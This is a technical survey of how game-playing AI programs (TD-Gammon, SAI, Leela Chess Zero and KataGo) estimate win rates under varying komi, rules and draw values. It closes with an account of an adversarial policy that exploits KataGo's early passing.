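TD-Gammon's gammon rates come from games in which a gammon was worth exactly twice a plain win. A player who needs a gammon will take more risks for the rest of the game, so the true gammon rate after the bold move is probably higher than 20 percent, and the loss rate is probably higher too.

Backgammon players can offer to double the stakes during a game, and an opponent who declines loses the current stake. TD-Gammon trained without doubling, and Tesauro added it afterwards by feeding the program's estimates into a doubling formula from the 1970s. In a 40-game session, former world champion Bill Robertie beat the program by one point and found only minor errors in its doubling and endgames.

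Doubling needs more accurate probabilities than choosing a move does. Tesauro's early networks made predictions that were accurate only to about 10 percent, while the best move and its alternatives usually differed by 1 percent or less. The networks could still play well, presumably because they made similar errors on the positions after two similar moves, and those errors cancel out when the moves are compared. A doubling decision compares the estimate for one position with a fixed threshold, so the error does not cancel out.

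### Forty-one win rates from one game

In Go, the results that matter for komi are the possible scores. Wu and colleagues built a multi-labelled value network with 41 outputs, each estimating Black's chance of winning at a different komi. The komi values run from −12.5 to 27.5, centred on 7.5, whereas a complete set would run from −361.5 to 361.5. The outputs share every layer of the network except the last, so they add little computation.

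Wu and colleagues needed exact scores to label the training data, so they continued each of their 30 million self-play games until every point on the board had a settled owner, instead of stopping once the winner was clear. Each game supplied 41 labels, one for each komi value, instead of a single label. If Black finished $n$ points ahead before komi, the label was a win for Black at every komi below $n$ and a loss at every komi above $n$.

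The position mentioned earlier, where the network gave Black a 42.4 percent chance of winning at a komi of 6.5 and 34.0 percent at 7.5, comes from a game that Black finished 3 points ahead before komi. It is therefore labelled a win for Black at a komi of up to 2.5 and a loss from 3.5 upwards. The network also gave Black an 80 percent chance at −3.5, 68 percent at 0.5 and 20 percent at 12.5. Its estimate fell below 50 percent between 4.5 and 5.5, which amounts to predicting a 5-point lead, 2 points more than the actual margin.

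The difference between two neighbouring outputs is the probability of one exact score. Black wins at 6.5 but loses at 7.5 only with a lead of exactly 7, so the chance of that lead is 42.4 percent minus 34.0 percent. The same subtraction gives a distribution over Black's final lead:

| Black's lead | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 6.8% | 7.9% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.03% | 8.4% | 7.4% | 5.9% |

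The 6-point lead has almost no probability because area scoring rarely produces an even difference. A program could use these probabilities with any utility that depends on the score, as long as the score stays within the network's range.

Wu and colleagues checked the predicted scores against games from the KGS server. At the start of the game, the network predicted the final score exactly in about 8 percent of games, within 2 points in about 20 percent, and within 6 points in about 45 percent. Near the end, these figures were about 32, 75 and 92 percent. Some of the misses occurred because human players make mistakes or give up points to stay safe, and because KGS uses Japanese rules, which can shift a score by a point.

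### Accuracy and playing strength

The extra outputs also improved the estimates at the original komi of 7.5. Wu and colleagues trained four networks on the same self-play games. One had a single output, one had 41, and the other two added 361 ownership outputs to these designs. Each ownership output predicts who will own one intersection at the end of the game. The error below is half the average squared difference between prediction and result over 10,000 KGS games, so a constant guess of 50 percent would score 0.5. The win rates come from 500 games against the single-output network at one second per move.

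| Network | Error | Win rate against single output |
|---|---|---|
| Single output | 0.3539 | – |
| 41 outputs | 0.3461 | 60.4% |
| Single output with ownership | 0.3537 | 60.6% |
| 41 outputs with ownership | 0.3481 | 67.6% |

(For the single output with ownership, the paper also prints 66.6 percent, which doesn't match the loser's 39.4 percent.)

The 67.6 percent result is the best known, but the komi outputs account for only part of it. Ownership outputs alone helped about as much in play, although they barely reduced the error. When the three improved networks played each other, none won more than 52.8 percent of its games, with a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. Both additions probably help because their labels reflect the margin of a win, which a single win-or-loss label leaves out.

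At a komi of 6.5 the matching output reduced the error only slightly. In the 0.5-komi games, where Black was usually the weaker player, the matching output started out worse than the single-output network. It gave Black 63 percent on the empty board, or 0.26 on the scale from −1 to +1, but Black won only 39.88 percent of these games. Its expected error was therefore

$$\tfrac12\left[0.3988\,(1-0.26)^2+0.6012\,(-1-0.26)^2\right]\approx 0.59$$

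which agrees with the 0.6 that Wu and colleagues measured. The single-output network started near 50 percent and had an error of about 0.5. The network had learned from games between equals, and a different utility can't supply information about a difference in skill.

### Handicap games with 41 outputs

A program that has a win rate for every komi can choose a false komi directly. Wu and colleagues' method averages the network's and the rollouts' win-rate estimates at each komi. If the average at the real komi is outside the range of 45 to 55 percent, the program targets the nearest komi whose average is within it. For example, if the real komi is 7.5 and Black's win rate is 57 percent at 10.5 and 53 percent at 11.5, the target is 11.5. The program moves the komi only part of the way to the target, and that fraction shrinks as the game goes on, as in the older score-based method.

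They tested this in handicap games with a komi of 0.5. Their program CGI played White against an early version of itself, with 250 games per setting. They limited the handicap to four stones because each stone is worth about 7 points and the network's outputs go no higher than 27.5. The table gives CGI's win rates.

| Network and method | 1 stone | 2 stones | 3 stones | 4 stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
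| 41 outputs, real komi | 74.0% | 50.0% | 30.4% | 10.8% |
| 41 outputs, win-rate method | 71.6% | 46.8% | 30.4% | 9.2% |
| 41 outputs, score-based method | 76.0% | 58.0% | 38.0% | 22.0% |
| 41 outputs, new method | 80.0% | 57.2% | 41.6% | 18.4% |
| Single output, score-based method | 75.6% | 52.0% | 33.2% | 10.4% |
| Single output, new method | 73.2% | 53.2% | 30.8% | 10.4% |

The rise from 30.4 to 41.6 percent at three stones is more than chance would explain. The new method and the score-based method are too close to rank, since most of these figures have a margin of error of 5 or 6 percentage points. The win-rate method, which had worked best in Pachi, didn't help here. Wu and colleagues attribute this to its one-point steps being too slow for a network whose estimates react strongly to komi. The new method won 83.2 percent of even games, compared with 80.8 percent with the real komi,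 a difference within the margin of error.

The single-output network did worse with both methods. The paper gives no handicap results for that network at the real komi, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from it being weaker in general.

### SAI: a curve from two numbers

SAI, a modified version of Leela Zero, needs only two outputs to cover every komi. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018) assumed that a player's win rate rises along an S-shaped curve as the player receives more points:

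$$\rho_s(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_s(\alpha_s+k_s+x)}}$$

Here $\alpha_s$ is the lead that the player to move is expected to have on the board, and $\beta_s$ is the steepness of the curve. A high $\beta_s$ means that the score is nearly settled. The komi $k_s$ is positive if White is to move and negative if Black is, and $x$ is any number of hypothetical extra points. The network outputs $\alpha_s$ and $\beta_s$, and the code supplies $k_s$ and $x$.

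The curve loses some of the detail in the 41-output network's predictions. A curve through two points from Wu and colleagues' example, 68 percent at a komi of 0.5 and 34 percent at 7.5, has an $\alpha$ of about 4.2 and a $\beta$ of about 0.20. At a komi of 12.5, it gives Black a 16 percent chance of winning, while the network gave 20 percent. Area scoring makes komi values of 5.5 and 6.5 nearly equivalent, and the network gave 42 percent for both, but the curve gives 44 and 39 percent.

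Training a network to predict two numbers is harder than training it to predict one, because a game has one result at one komi, and infinitely many pairs of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ produce the same win rate there. Morandin and colleagues solved this by sometimes branching a new game from a position in a finished one, with the komi set so that the network predicts equal chances for both players. If Black is 20 points ahead on the board, for instance, the new game gets a komi of about 20. The original game and its branch provide results at two places on the curve. Complete games also vary in komi, with values drawn from the current network's curve for the empty board.

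Branching also reduces the problem of players pursuing the old goal, because both sides search with the new komi in the branch and so try to win at that komi. The 41 labels of Wu and colleagues all come from one game played for one komi. Suppose White is 10.5 points ahead at a komi of 7.5, so Black trails by 3 points on the board. If White plays safely and wins by half a point, Black finishes 7 points ahead on the board, and the labels count the game as a Black win at komi values of both 0.5 and 6.5. White could have won at those values too but had no reason to try.

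For this reason, Morandin and colleagues reject scoring one game under many komi. They argue that it works only if the players learn to get the best possible score, whereas branching requires only that they learn to win. The objection is a good one, but the problem was probably limited in Wu and colleagues' case because their games came from a policy network without search. That network had mostly learned to imitate strong human players and was less prone to slack play than a search that maximises the win rate.

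Morandin and colleagues also object that labels from one game can't determine $\beta$. This seems too strong. One game gives a sharp step from win to loss, but a network averages over many games from similar positions, and the 41-output network did learn gradual curves. *SAI*, a later paper by Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), adds that training 41 win rates on one game isn't robust, and that Wu and colleagues hadn't tested their network against professional-level players. The 41 labels do contain less information than 41 separate games would, since they all follow from one final score.

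### Results on small boards

Morandin and colleagues first trained SAI on a 7-by-7 board, where most runs took less than a week on three ordinary computers. Early runs were weaker than a version of Leela Zero trained for the same board. The major improvement came in the ninth run, when they gave every position the same 2.5 percent chance of starting a branch. The best networks estimated Black's advantage on the empty board at about 9 points, the known fair komi for that size. Near the end of the game, the predicted score was typically within half a point of the actual score.

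The second output, $\beta$, was useful in one difficult position, where Black led by 13 points but a network could easily misclassify living stones as dead or dead stones as alive. The estimates of 63 Leela Zero networks were spread almost evenly between a certain loss and a certain win, and there was no way to tell from a single estimate that it was unreliable. The score estimates of the 13 SAI networks also varied, with an average lead of 12.5 points and a standard deviation of 6. But their average $\beta$ was only 0.57, which indicated that the score was uncertain, since SAI reached values above 5 near the end of a game.

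Morandin and colleagues completed two training runs on a 9-by-9 board, and both gave a fair komi of 7. They then picked three of the strongest networks at random and made the komi progressively worse for them. The table gives their average win rates over up to 400 games per setting, half with each colour.

| Opponent | Even (7.5) | 2 points worse | 4 points | 6 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
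| Itself | 49.0% | 22.8% | 14.7% | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Much weaker network | 81.3% | 84.0% | 73.8% | 50.6% | 5.6% |
| Weakest network | 97.0% | 93.8% | 83.9% | 64.4% | 16.4% |

Without further training, the strong networks could give away 6 points on a small board and win most games against the weakest network, which was better than a strong amateur. Every opponent was an SAI network, though, so the table doesn't show how much worse a network with a fixed komi would have done.

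SAI's two matches against humans in May 2019 are better evidence that it could adapt to new komi values. It beat the professional Hayashi Kozo 3–0 at the normal komi. Against Oh Chimin, an amateur of professional strength, its handicap increased by 2 points after each win. Playing White, SAI won at komi values of 7.5, 5.5 and 3.5 and lost at 1.5. It then took Black at 13.5, again a 6-point handicap, and won by 1.5 points. Oh repeated his moves from the 3.5 game in the 1.5 game, and the two games were identical for 15 moves until SAI chose a different move. The network doesn't receive komi as an input, so its policy was the same in both games, and the new komi could affect the choice only through the values in the search.

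### Playing for a larger margin

The win-rate curve can also correct slack play. Morandin and colleagues considered using the expected score as the value but rejected it, because a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a likely narrow win. For example, a 10 percent chance of winning by 50 points and a 90 percent chance of losing by half a point give an expected score of 4.55 points. A program that maximised expected score would prefer this to a certain win by half a point.

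SAI instead calculates win rates as if it had a handicap when it is ahead and a bonus when it is behind. Suppose it leads by 20 points after komi and $\beta$ is 0.2. A move that keeps the lead has a win rate of 98.2 percent, and one that gives up 2 points has 97.3 percent. With a 20-point handicap, the same moves have win rates of 50 and 40 percent, which a search can easily distinguish. A parameter $\lambda$, normally between 0 and 1, limits how close to even the adjusted game can be, and SAI averages the win rate over a range of handicaps up to that limit.

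The program fixes this range at the position where it has to move and uses it throughout the search. If it chose a new range at every leaf, it would evaluate the losing position after a blunder with a hypothetical bonus, making the blunder look less serious than it was.

In the 9-by-9 tests, Morandin and colleagues found that playing for larger margins lowered the win rate. When the strong networks played only to win, they beat the weakest network as White in 97.2 percent of games, by an average of 7.5 points. The most aggressive setting, which always treated the game as even, raised the average winning margin by 23.7 points but cut the win rate to 80.8 percent. It also cut their win rate as Black against equally strong opponents from 30.0 to 0.5 percent. With a slightly milder setting, which the program used only when its win rate was above 50 percent, the margin against the weakest network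 rose by 28.7 points and the strong networks still won 90.7 percent of games.

In severe handicap games, where SAI was far behind, evaluating positions with a hypothetical bonus helped only sometimes. With two black stones on the board and a komi of 6.5, two of the three strong networks won less than 5 percent of their games as White without the bonus, but 12.0 and 22.5 percent with $\lambda$ at 0.5. The third network showed no clear change, and results at less severe handicaps were inconsistent.

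### Changing the worth of a draw

Chess has only three results, so three probabilities are enough to calculate the expected score under any scoring system. According to *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), all Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) networks have predicted wins, draws and losses separately since July 2019. Older networks followed AlphaZero and counted a draw as half a win. The separate probabilities provide information that a single evaluation leaves out. In one drawn game between Lc0 and Stockfish in the 2020 final of a computer championship, Stockfish rated every position from move 22 on as exactly equal, while Lc0 put the chance of a draw below 50 percent until move 50. In another drawn game from the same match, Lc0 rated a draw as certain from early on.

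If $W$, $D$ and $L$ are the three probabilities for one player and $d$ is the worth of a draw to that player, the value of a position is

$$Q = W - L + d\,D$$

One of Lc0's sample outputs gives the player to move a 39.5 percent chance of winning, 32.4 percent of drawing and 28.1 percent of losing. In ordinary chess, a draw is worth $d = 0$, so the position's value is +0.11, a small advantage for that player. If the player is White and a draw counts as a Black win, $d = -1$ and the value is −0.21, a clear disadvantage.

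Chess players call this way of scoring draws Armageddon and use it for tie-breaks, usually giving White extra time on the clock. In 2019, members of the computer-chess forum TalkChess were looking for rule changes that would give White enough advantage to make Armageddon fair. In *opposite castling armageddon*, Kaufman concluded that his first idea, a change to the castling rules, left White too weak. Another member doubted that conventional chess programs could easily play for the new goal, because they generally don't estimate how likely a draw is. The member pointed to Lc0's new output as an exception.

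In a later thread, *AlphaZero No Castling Chess*, a member reported an overnight match between the conventional program Komodo and Fat Fritz, a commercial version of Lc0, in which Black was not allowed to castle. White won 98 games, Black won 9, and 69 were drawn, so White scored 75.3 percent under normal scoring and 55.7 percent under Armageddon rules. If Black had won no games, the same 75.3 percent would have meant only 50.6 percent under Armageddon rules, so a single expected score isn't enough to convert from one rule to the other. Fat Fritz was probably still playing for ordinary results. Elsewhere in the thread, Kaufman saw less point in testing Lc0, since it had no setting for playing for wins as White and draws as Black.

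Lc0 gained that setting three months later, in March, when version 0.24 let users set the value of a draw separately for White and Black (Lc0, 2020). The developers expected little effect on existing networks, because the setting changes the values in the search but not the policy. They said one could also use it during training, and in a test run called T71.5 they trained a network only on Armageddon games.

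The results were disappointing. Three years later, Lc0 (2023) reported that the draw setting had little influence on the program's choice of openings. Armageddon play also suffered because, between strong engines, White has too small a chance of winning from the normal starting position. Recent strong networks estimate the chance of a draw there at about 58 percent, so White could win at most about 42 percent of games. When one side loses most games whatever it plays, a search has difficulty telling that side's moves apart, as it does in a lopsided game of Go.

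The predicted draw rate also depends on how Lc0 plays its training games. These games include deliberately random moves, some of which are blunders that decide games between otherwise equal players. To make the predictions more realistic, the developers changed the amount of randomness and began correcting the training data for these blunders. Version 0.30, released in 2023, also let users adjust the three probabilities to the strength of the players. This adjustment didn't change the policy, so the developers advised users to let the search examine at least 10,000 positions before relying on the adjusted values.

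## KataGo: komi and rules as inputs, 2019 to 2026

David Wu (not the Wu whose network had 41 outputs) first published KataGo in 2019. Its network takes the komi and rules as inputs along with the stones, whereas SAI's network could estimate the win rate at any komi but never received the komi of the game in progress. KataGo trains on self-play games that vary both the komi and the rules, and this combination of extra inputs and varied games is called conditioning. After training, an operator can set a different komi by changing an input, without changing the weights.

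### Ten numbers beside the board

The network has two inputs. One is a stack of 18 grids that show the stones, the recent moves and some tactical facts, such as which stones are close to capture. The other is a list of ten numbers about the game as a whole:

| How many | What they describe |
|---|---|
| 5 | Whether each of the last five moves was a pass |
| 1 | Komi divided by 15, positive if the player to move receives it and negative if the opponent does |
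| 2 | The ko rule |
| 1 | Whether the rules allow suicide |
| 1 | Whether komi and board size make the final margin odd or even |

In a ko, the players could capture and recapture a single stone forever. The simple ko rule forbids recapturing immediately. Positional superko forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, and situational superko forbids it only if the same player would be to move again. Suicide is a move that removes the player's own stones. The last number helps the network account for the steps in the win rate under area scoring.

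The grids go through a convolution, a layer that computes new values for each point from the 5-by-5 area around it. The result is a set of channels, each a grid with one number per point. (The largest network in the first training run had 256 channels.) A separate layer turns the ten numbers into one number per channel, called a bias, and adds it to every point of that channel:

$$h_c(x,y)=\text{conv}_c(x,y)+\sum_{j=1}^{10}W_{cj}\,g_j$$

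Here $g_j$ are the ten numbers and $W_{cj}$ are weights that training adjusts.

Raising a channel by the same amount across the whole board can have different effects in different places. Suppose White is to move and a channel has a komi weight of 0.9. A komi of 7.5 enters as 0.5 and raises the whole channel by 0.45, while a komi of 6.5 raises it by 0.39. If the convolution gave −0.42 in the corner and 0.10 in the centre, the corner total is 0.03 at the higher komi and −0.03 at the lower one, and the centre total is 0.55 or 0.49. The next layers rescale these values and replace negative ones with zero. Ignoring the rescaling, the lower komi sets the channel to zero in the corner but reduces it by only about a tenth in the centre.

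Whether a given komi is enough to win depends on the score of the whole board, but a convolution covers only a small area at a time. Two or three blocks of the network therefore include global pooling, which takes the mean, the mean scaled by the board's width, and the maximum of some channels over the entire board and turns them into biases for other channels. Suppose a channel contained +1 at every point that will end up Black's and −1 at every point that will end up White's. If Black leads by 7 points, the mean is 7/361, or about 0.019. Later layers could combine this with a komi of 7.5 to compute that Black is half a point short, and make that information available at every point. The architecture allows such a channel, though nobody has shown that KataGo contains exactly this one.

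Wu also gives a strategic reason for pooling. In many games, strong players choose simple moves when ahead and complicated ones when behind, so the best local move depends on the overall situation. The part of the network that produces the policy has its own pooling step, so KataGo's move probabilities can change with the komi.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of network a universal value function approximator. An ordinary value network estimates $V(s)$, the value of a position $s$ for one fixed goal. A universal one estimates $V(s,g)$, taking the goal $g$ as an input, and trains on many goals so that it can also handle others in between. For KataGo, $g$ is the komi and the rules.

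When new utilities are applied to old predictions, those predictions come from players who pursued a different goal. KataGo avoids this problem by training with komi and rules as inputs, so its training results for a komi of 0.5 come from games in which both sides tried to win at 0.5. This works only for komi values and rules that the training games cover well enough.

### Win, score and ownership

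KataGo's value network estimates the probabilities of a win, a loss and "no result", which some rules allow when a position keeps repeating. It predicts the final score after komi as an average with a standard deviation, and also as a probability for each possible score. It gives every intersection an ownership value between −1 and +1, where +1 means it will certainly belong to the player to move.

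KataGo runs one small group of layers once for every possible score, with that score as an input, instead of having a separate output for each komi as the older 41-output network did. There are 842 possible scores, enough to cover a player who owns the whole board and receives another 60 points of komi. During play, the search mainly uses the win probability. It also adds a smaller bonus for score, which is most useful in handicap games.

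The score and ownership outputs also make training more efficient. If KataGo loses a game because it misjudged one corner, the ownership labels show where the mistake was, which the result alone can't, because its ownership predictions are most wrong in that corner. To get these labels, KataGo plays its training games to the end instead of resigning.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) checked KataGo's ownership estimates against Leela Zero's playouts of 50 positions from AlphaGo's games against professionals. Leela Zero played out each position 200 times, and the paper compared the average owner of each empty point with KataGo's estimate. The correlation was mostly between 0.70 and 0.98, and the average error was mostly between 0.15 and 0.35 on a scale from −1 to +1. The two programs, which were trained differently, thus broadly agreed about who would own each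 point, though far from exactly.

The predicted score is harder to interpret because it depends on how KataGo would play the rest of the game. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu wrote that some training runs produced slightly more aggressive networks, and that these small differences added up to different score predictions. He proposed replacing the output with the number of points by which a position differs from a fair one, although this would reduce self-play efficiency by several percent.

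### Training on many versions of Go

In the first run, Wu drew each game's komi from a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, or 10 in 5 percent of games. He cut off the distributions at three standard deviations, so komi ranged from 4 to 10 in most games and from −23 to 37 in the rest. He then rounded it to a whole or half point.

With these settings, the network trains on far more games at some komi values than at others. About 17 percent of the komi values drawn are 7.5, and another 17 percent are 6.5. Only about 0.08 percent are 0.5, the usual komi in handicap games, or roughly 3,400 of the run's 4.2 million games. About 500 games have a komi of 27.5. In some additional games, which began with extra black moves or a deliberately odd opening, the program adjusted the komi to try to make the position fair.

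Each self-play game used either positional or situational superko and either allowed or forbade suicide, with equal chances. Board sizes ranged from 9-by-9 to 19-by-19. A new network had to win at least 100 of 200 test games against the current one before it could take over self-play. The test games always had a komi of 7.5, so a network that had become worse at unusual komi values could still pass.

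In a later run, KataGo varied the komi around its own estimate of what was fair for the rules and board size, and the game results corrected that estimate for future games. A small share of games had a much less fair komi, which could be zero, double the normal amount or negative. Wu described this method in a forum thread, *AI Training*, after Elom0 suggested training without komi so that a network would have no bias towards any particular value.

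Version 1.3 added more rules. The rules page for KataGo 1.3 lists area and territory scoring and three "tax" settings. With no tax, all surrounded points count. The second setting gives no points for empty space in a seki, a standoff in which neither side can safely capture the other. The third also takes two points from a player for each separate living group. A "button" option gives half a point to the first player who passes. KataGo doesn't support the button with territory scoring, so these options, the three ko rules and the suicide rule make 54 combinations.

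No single combination of rules accounts for much of the training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports Wu's estimate that the most common one, a slightly modified version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, made up a few percent of the training data. The estimate rises to 10 to 20 percent if it includes rules that differ only in minor ways, such as the treatment of ko.

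Adding these options required a new network. According to the release notes for KataGo 1.3, existing training runs could not continue because the training targets and data format had changed. Old networks still worked in the new version, and users could give a new network a head start by training it on games the old ones played under the new system.

### Japanese rules for a program that may play at random

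Territory scoring was much harder to add than a new komi. In the forum thread *KataGo planned rules*, Wu said he understood why "no Go programmer wants to touch this stuff if they can help it". Human players usually agree at the end on which stones are dead, and Japanese rules settle disputes by considering how play would continue. A self-play program must score the game from the moves alone. Wu added that the rules must produce a result even if both players move at random, as they do when training starts.

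His solution was to let the game continue after both players pass. Under ordinary territory scoring, a player who captured dead stones this way would lose points. KataGo's version has two cleanup phases, and in the second one each move earns a point. Suppose White needs three moves inside its own territory to capture a dead black stone, while Black passes. The moves fill three points of territory and earn three points, so White ends up with the same score as if the players had agreed that the stone was dead.

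The first cleanup phase changes only the ko rules. If it also let players make protective moves without losing a point, they might waste ko threats to pass at the right time, because those moves lose a point before the cleanup. Real Japanese games have no such contest over when to pass. Wu's rules still differ from the official ones in a few unusual positions.

### Strength and efficiency

KataGo became very strong at standard Go even though it trained on many versions of the game. Its main comparison was with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against it, or 60 percent, when both programs ran 1,600 simulations per move. It also won 246 and 254 games in two other 400-game matches with roughly equal thinking time.

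Wu estimates that KataGo needed about a fiftieth of ELF's computation. KataGo included many improvements besides varied rules, so this comparison doesn't show that varied rules make training more efficient. To measure the effects of individual features, he ran shorter trainings of about two days, each with one feature removed, and rated the resulting networks in Elo points. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent scores about 76 percent against them.

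| Feature removed | Elo | Loss | Extra training to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1329 | – | – |
| Ownership and score targets | 1139 | 190 | 65% |
| Global pooling | 1153 | 176 | 60% |
| Go-specific inputs and passing shortcuts | 1168 | 161 | 55% |

A difference of 190 points means that the full version would win about 75 percent of games against the one without ownership and score targets. This is good evidence that predicting more than the winner helps. The games used a komi of 7.5, though, so they don't show whether the extra outputs help KataGo adapt to other komi values. Global pooling seems well suited to comparing komi with the score, but its benefit was also measured only at the normal komi.

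No run kept the komi and rules fixed, so the effect of varying them on efficiency and strength remains unknown. Wu thought it was probably small, apart from providing some necessary randomness. This is plausible for komi, since a network learns nearly the same skills from games at 6 or 8 points as from games at 7. It is less obvious for the later rule options, which change how a game ends more than komi does.

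### Different fair komi on small boards

KataGo's opening books are the clearest demonstration that one program can judge positions differently under different rules. A book is a large tree of analysed opening moves. The developers built separate books for area scoring and for KataGo's approximation of Japanese rules, using the komi at which perfect play appears to end in a draw:

| Board | 6×5 | 6×6 | 7×5 | 8×5 | 7×7 | 8×8 | 9×9 |
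|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area scoring | 4 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Japanese-like rules | 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 6 |

The one-point difference usually comes from who fills the last neutral point between the two sides' territories. That point counts under area scoring but not under territory scoring. On both 9-by-9 and full-size boards, the margin before komi is nearly always odd under area scoring. If Black leads by 6 under Japanese rules, Black normally gets the last neutral point and leads by 7 under area scoring.

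KataGo corrected earlier human analysis of 7-by-7 Go. The consensus had been that Black wins by 9 points under both area scoring and Japanese rules. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) describes a cut by White on move 12 that reduces Black's lead to 8 under Japanese rules but leaves it at 9 under area scoring. Players had found the cut with KataGo's help in 2020. An earlier program had suggested the right moves in 2011, but its developers missed their significance because they had not tracked the score under Japanese rules.

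In some positions, the best move depends on the rules. In one 7-by-7 position, two moves each give Black an 8-point lead under Japanese rules. Under area scoring, one of them is a mistake, because White can create a seki and count the space inside it. Black then leads by only 7 points before komi and loses at the fair komi of 9. KataGo misjudged this variation in ordinary analysis, but the deeper search for the book corrected the error.

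In another position, Black can either play a probing move first or connect immediately. Under Japanese rules, Black leads by 6 points either way. Under area scoring, Black leads by 7 after the probe but only 5 after connecting, because White can delay two defensive moves until all neutral points are filled. This gives White an extra useful move, which territory scoring would not reward.

In 9-by-9 Go, some versions of KataGo avoid opening in the centre when a low komi puts Black ahead but favour it when a high komi puts Black behind, according to KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries*. The centre opening leads to complicated positions, so this may be the preference for complexity that Wu described in strong players. A policy that doesn't receive the komi as an input could not by itself show a preference that changes with komi.

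The books test the network combined with search. In each full search for the 7-by-7 book, KataGo ran about 15,000 simulations, then searched again with the best moves forbidden so that it would examine others. The search also used the correct scoring rule wherever a game ended, which happens quickly on a tiny board. The 9-by-9 books needed a network with extra training for that size. Nobody has proved that any of the results are optimal. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tested KataGo in positions that a program can solve exactly, and KataGo succeeded in 90.8 percent of its matches against the solver. In *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), the developer reports that most openings rated as draws kept that rating after the books grew by about 70 percent, but some variations changed from a draw to a win or a loss.

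### When a rule changes after training

A network learns what each rules input means from the games in which that input was set. In early 2021, the developers corrected a mistake in how KataGo's Japanese-like rules handled double ko death, in which a group tries to survive through two kos but Japanese rules count it as dead. Version 1 of the rules was supposed to handle this correctly but got even basic cases wrong.

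KataGo 1.8 and later versions score these positions properly, but networks trained before the correction may still misjudge them, according to KataGo's rules page (2021), so users need to update both the program and the network. The input for territory scoring has not changed, so an old network still predicts the old results from it, just as a network trained at a komi of 7.5 keeps predicting for 7.5 after someone changes the scoring code.

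The positions are rare. An earlier revision of the same rules probably affected fewer than 1 in 1,000 games. After the 2021 correction, the developers again continued training instead of starting over. The public run used the new rules, so later networks could learn them from new games.

Wu expected some other changes to need no retraining. Many Chinese tournaments forbid a repeating sequence in which a player sacrifices two stones and captures one in return. Wu wrote that a network trained under the simple ko rule should work for all practical purposes in a program that adds this ban. That seems reasonable, since the search would no longer consider the forbidden moves and the situation rarely arises, but he gave no test results.

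Rare positions can cause errors even when the rules stay the same. KataGo's documentation mentions errors in distinguishing Japanese from Chinese rules in unusual seki positions. The developers suspected batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using statistics from a batch of training positions. An important but seldom active channel can end up with a scale that is unsuitable during play. Leela Chess Zero had the same problem with pawns about to promote. KataGo's errors became less common in runs without batch normalisation, although the developers call this evidence anecdotal.

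### Extreme komi

No published matches seem to measure KataGo's strength at extreme komi or under rare combinations of rules, though users do try such settings. The release page for KataGo's special 9-by-9 network advises a komi of about 78.5 for games with many handicap stones, in which White tries to keep just one group alive. With a komi of 78.5, Black wins by 2.5 if Black owns all 81 points. If White keeps a group worth even two points, the board score is 79 to 2, and White wins by 1.5.

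The page recommends 78.5 rather than 80 or 80.5 to keep the network well away from a komi at which White would win even after losing every stone. This is sensible for a network that must estimate where the goal changes, but it doesn't show how well the network plays at such a high komi. Komi in KataGo's first run went no higher than 37, and very high values were still uncommon after training began to vary komi widely.

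Extreme inputs have also caused software problems. KataGo 1.12.0 fixed a possible bug with extreme komi, according to its release notes. In June 2025, version 1.16.2 changed how the program scales numbers inside the network, because very large boards or extreme komi could produce infinite values or crash the program. Neither fix is much evidence of how accurate the network's estimates are when it does return them.

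### Passing too early

KataGo also failed under rules it had trained on extensively. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent, called an adversary, to beat one strong KataGo network. At first KataGo played without search, choosing moves directly from its policy, which still made it about as strong as a top-100 European player. The adversary won 99.9 percent of these games, though its training used only 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo's. Human amateurs could beat the adversary.

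The adversary surrounded a small corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily have captured them. KataGo then passed, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game with the adversary's stones still on the board. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, every stone on the board counts as alive, and an empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player.

Suppose the adversary plays Black and has 40 stones on the board, 12 of which surround 15 empty points in a corner. KataGo has 39 stones, and the other 28 black stones lie in what should be White's territory. If none of White's large areas is free of black stones, the Tromp-Taylor score is

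$$40+15=55 \quad\text{to}\quad 39+6.5=45.5$$

and Black wins by 9.5 points. Human players would remove the 28 dead stones, leaving Black with 27 points and White with 334 before komi. (KataGo's modified rules remove some dead stones automatically, but only from areas whose owner would be safe even without making another move.)

One objection is that KataGo lost on a technicality. A person might also pass in such a position, expecting both players to agree that the scattered stones were dead. Some observers suggested that KataGo had learned to do the same or had a setting that encouraged it. The program does have options that make it pass earlier and make it easier to settle which stones are dead in online games against people.

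Wang and colleagues answer that they had turned these options off. Most of their games used a mode of the program that doesn't support them. KataGo had trained under variants of the Tromp-Taylor rules more than under any other set, and its network received the rules as an input. KataGo therefore lost under rules that its training should have prepared it for. Wu confirmed the weakness independently.

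The reply's account of the loss is convincing, but it doesn't explain why the policy passed. The behaviour may have carried over from training with territory scoring, under which KataGo can pass early and still capture dead stones in the cleanup phase. The same weights have to produce the right behaviour under both scoring rules, and only a few input numbers distinguish the two. Alternatively, self-play may rarely have produced boards full of hopeless stones at a point when either player was likely to pass. Testing a network trained only with area scoring would help to separate these explanations. In either case, supplying the right rule as an input did not guarantee that the policy would suit that rule in an unfamiliar position.

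The scoring code can correct this mistake quickly because two passes end the game. A search that tries a pass and the adversary's pass in reply reaches a finished game, which the code scores as a loss. With only 8 simulations per move, KataGo still lost 15 percent of games to the normal version of the adversary and 88 percent to a version that simulated KataGo's search.

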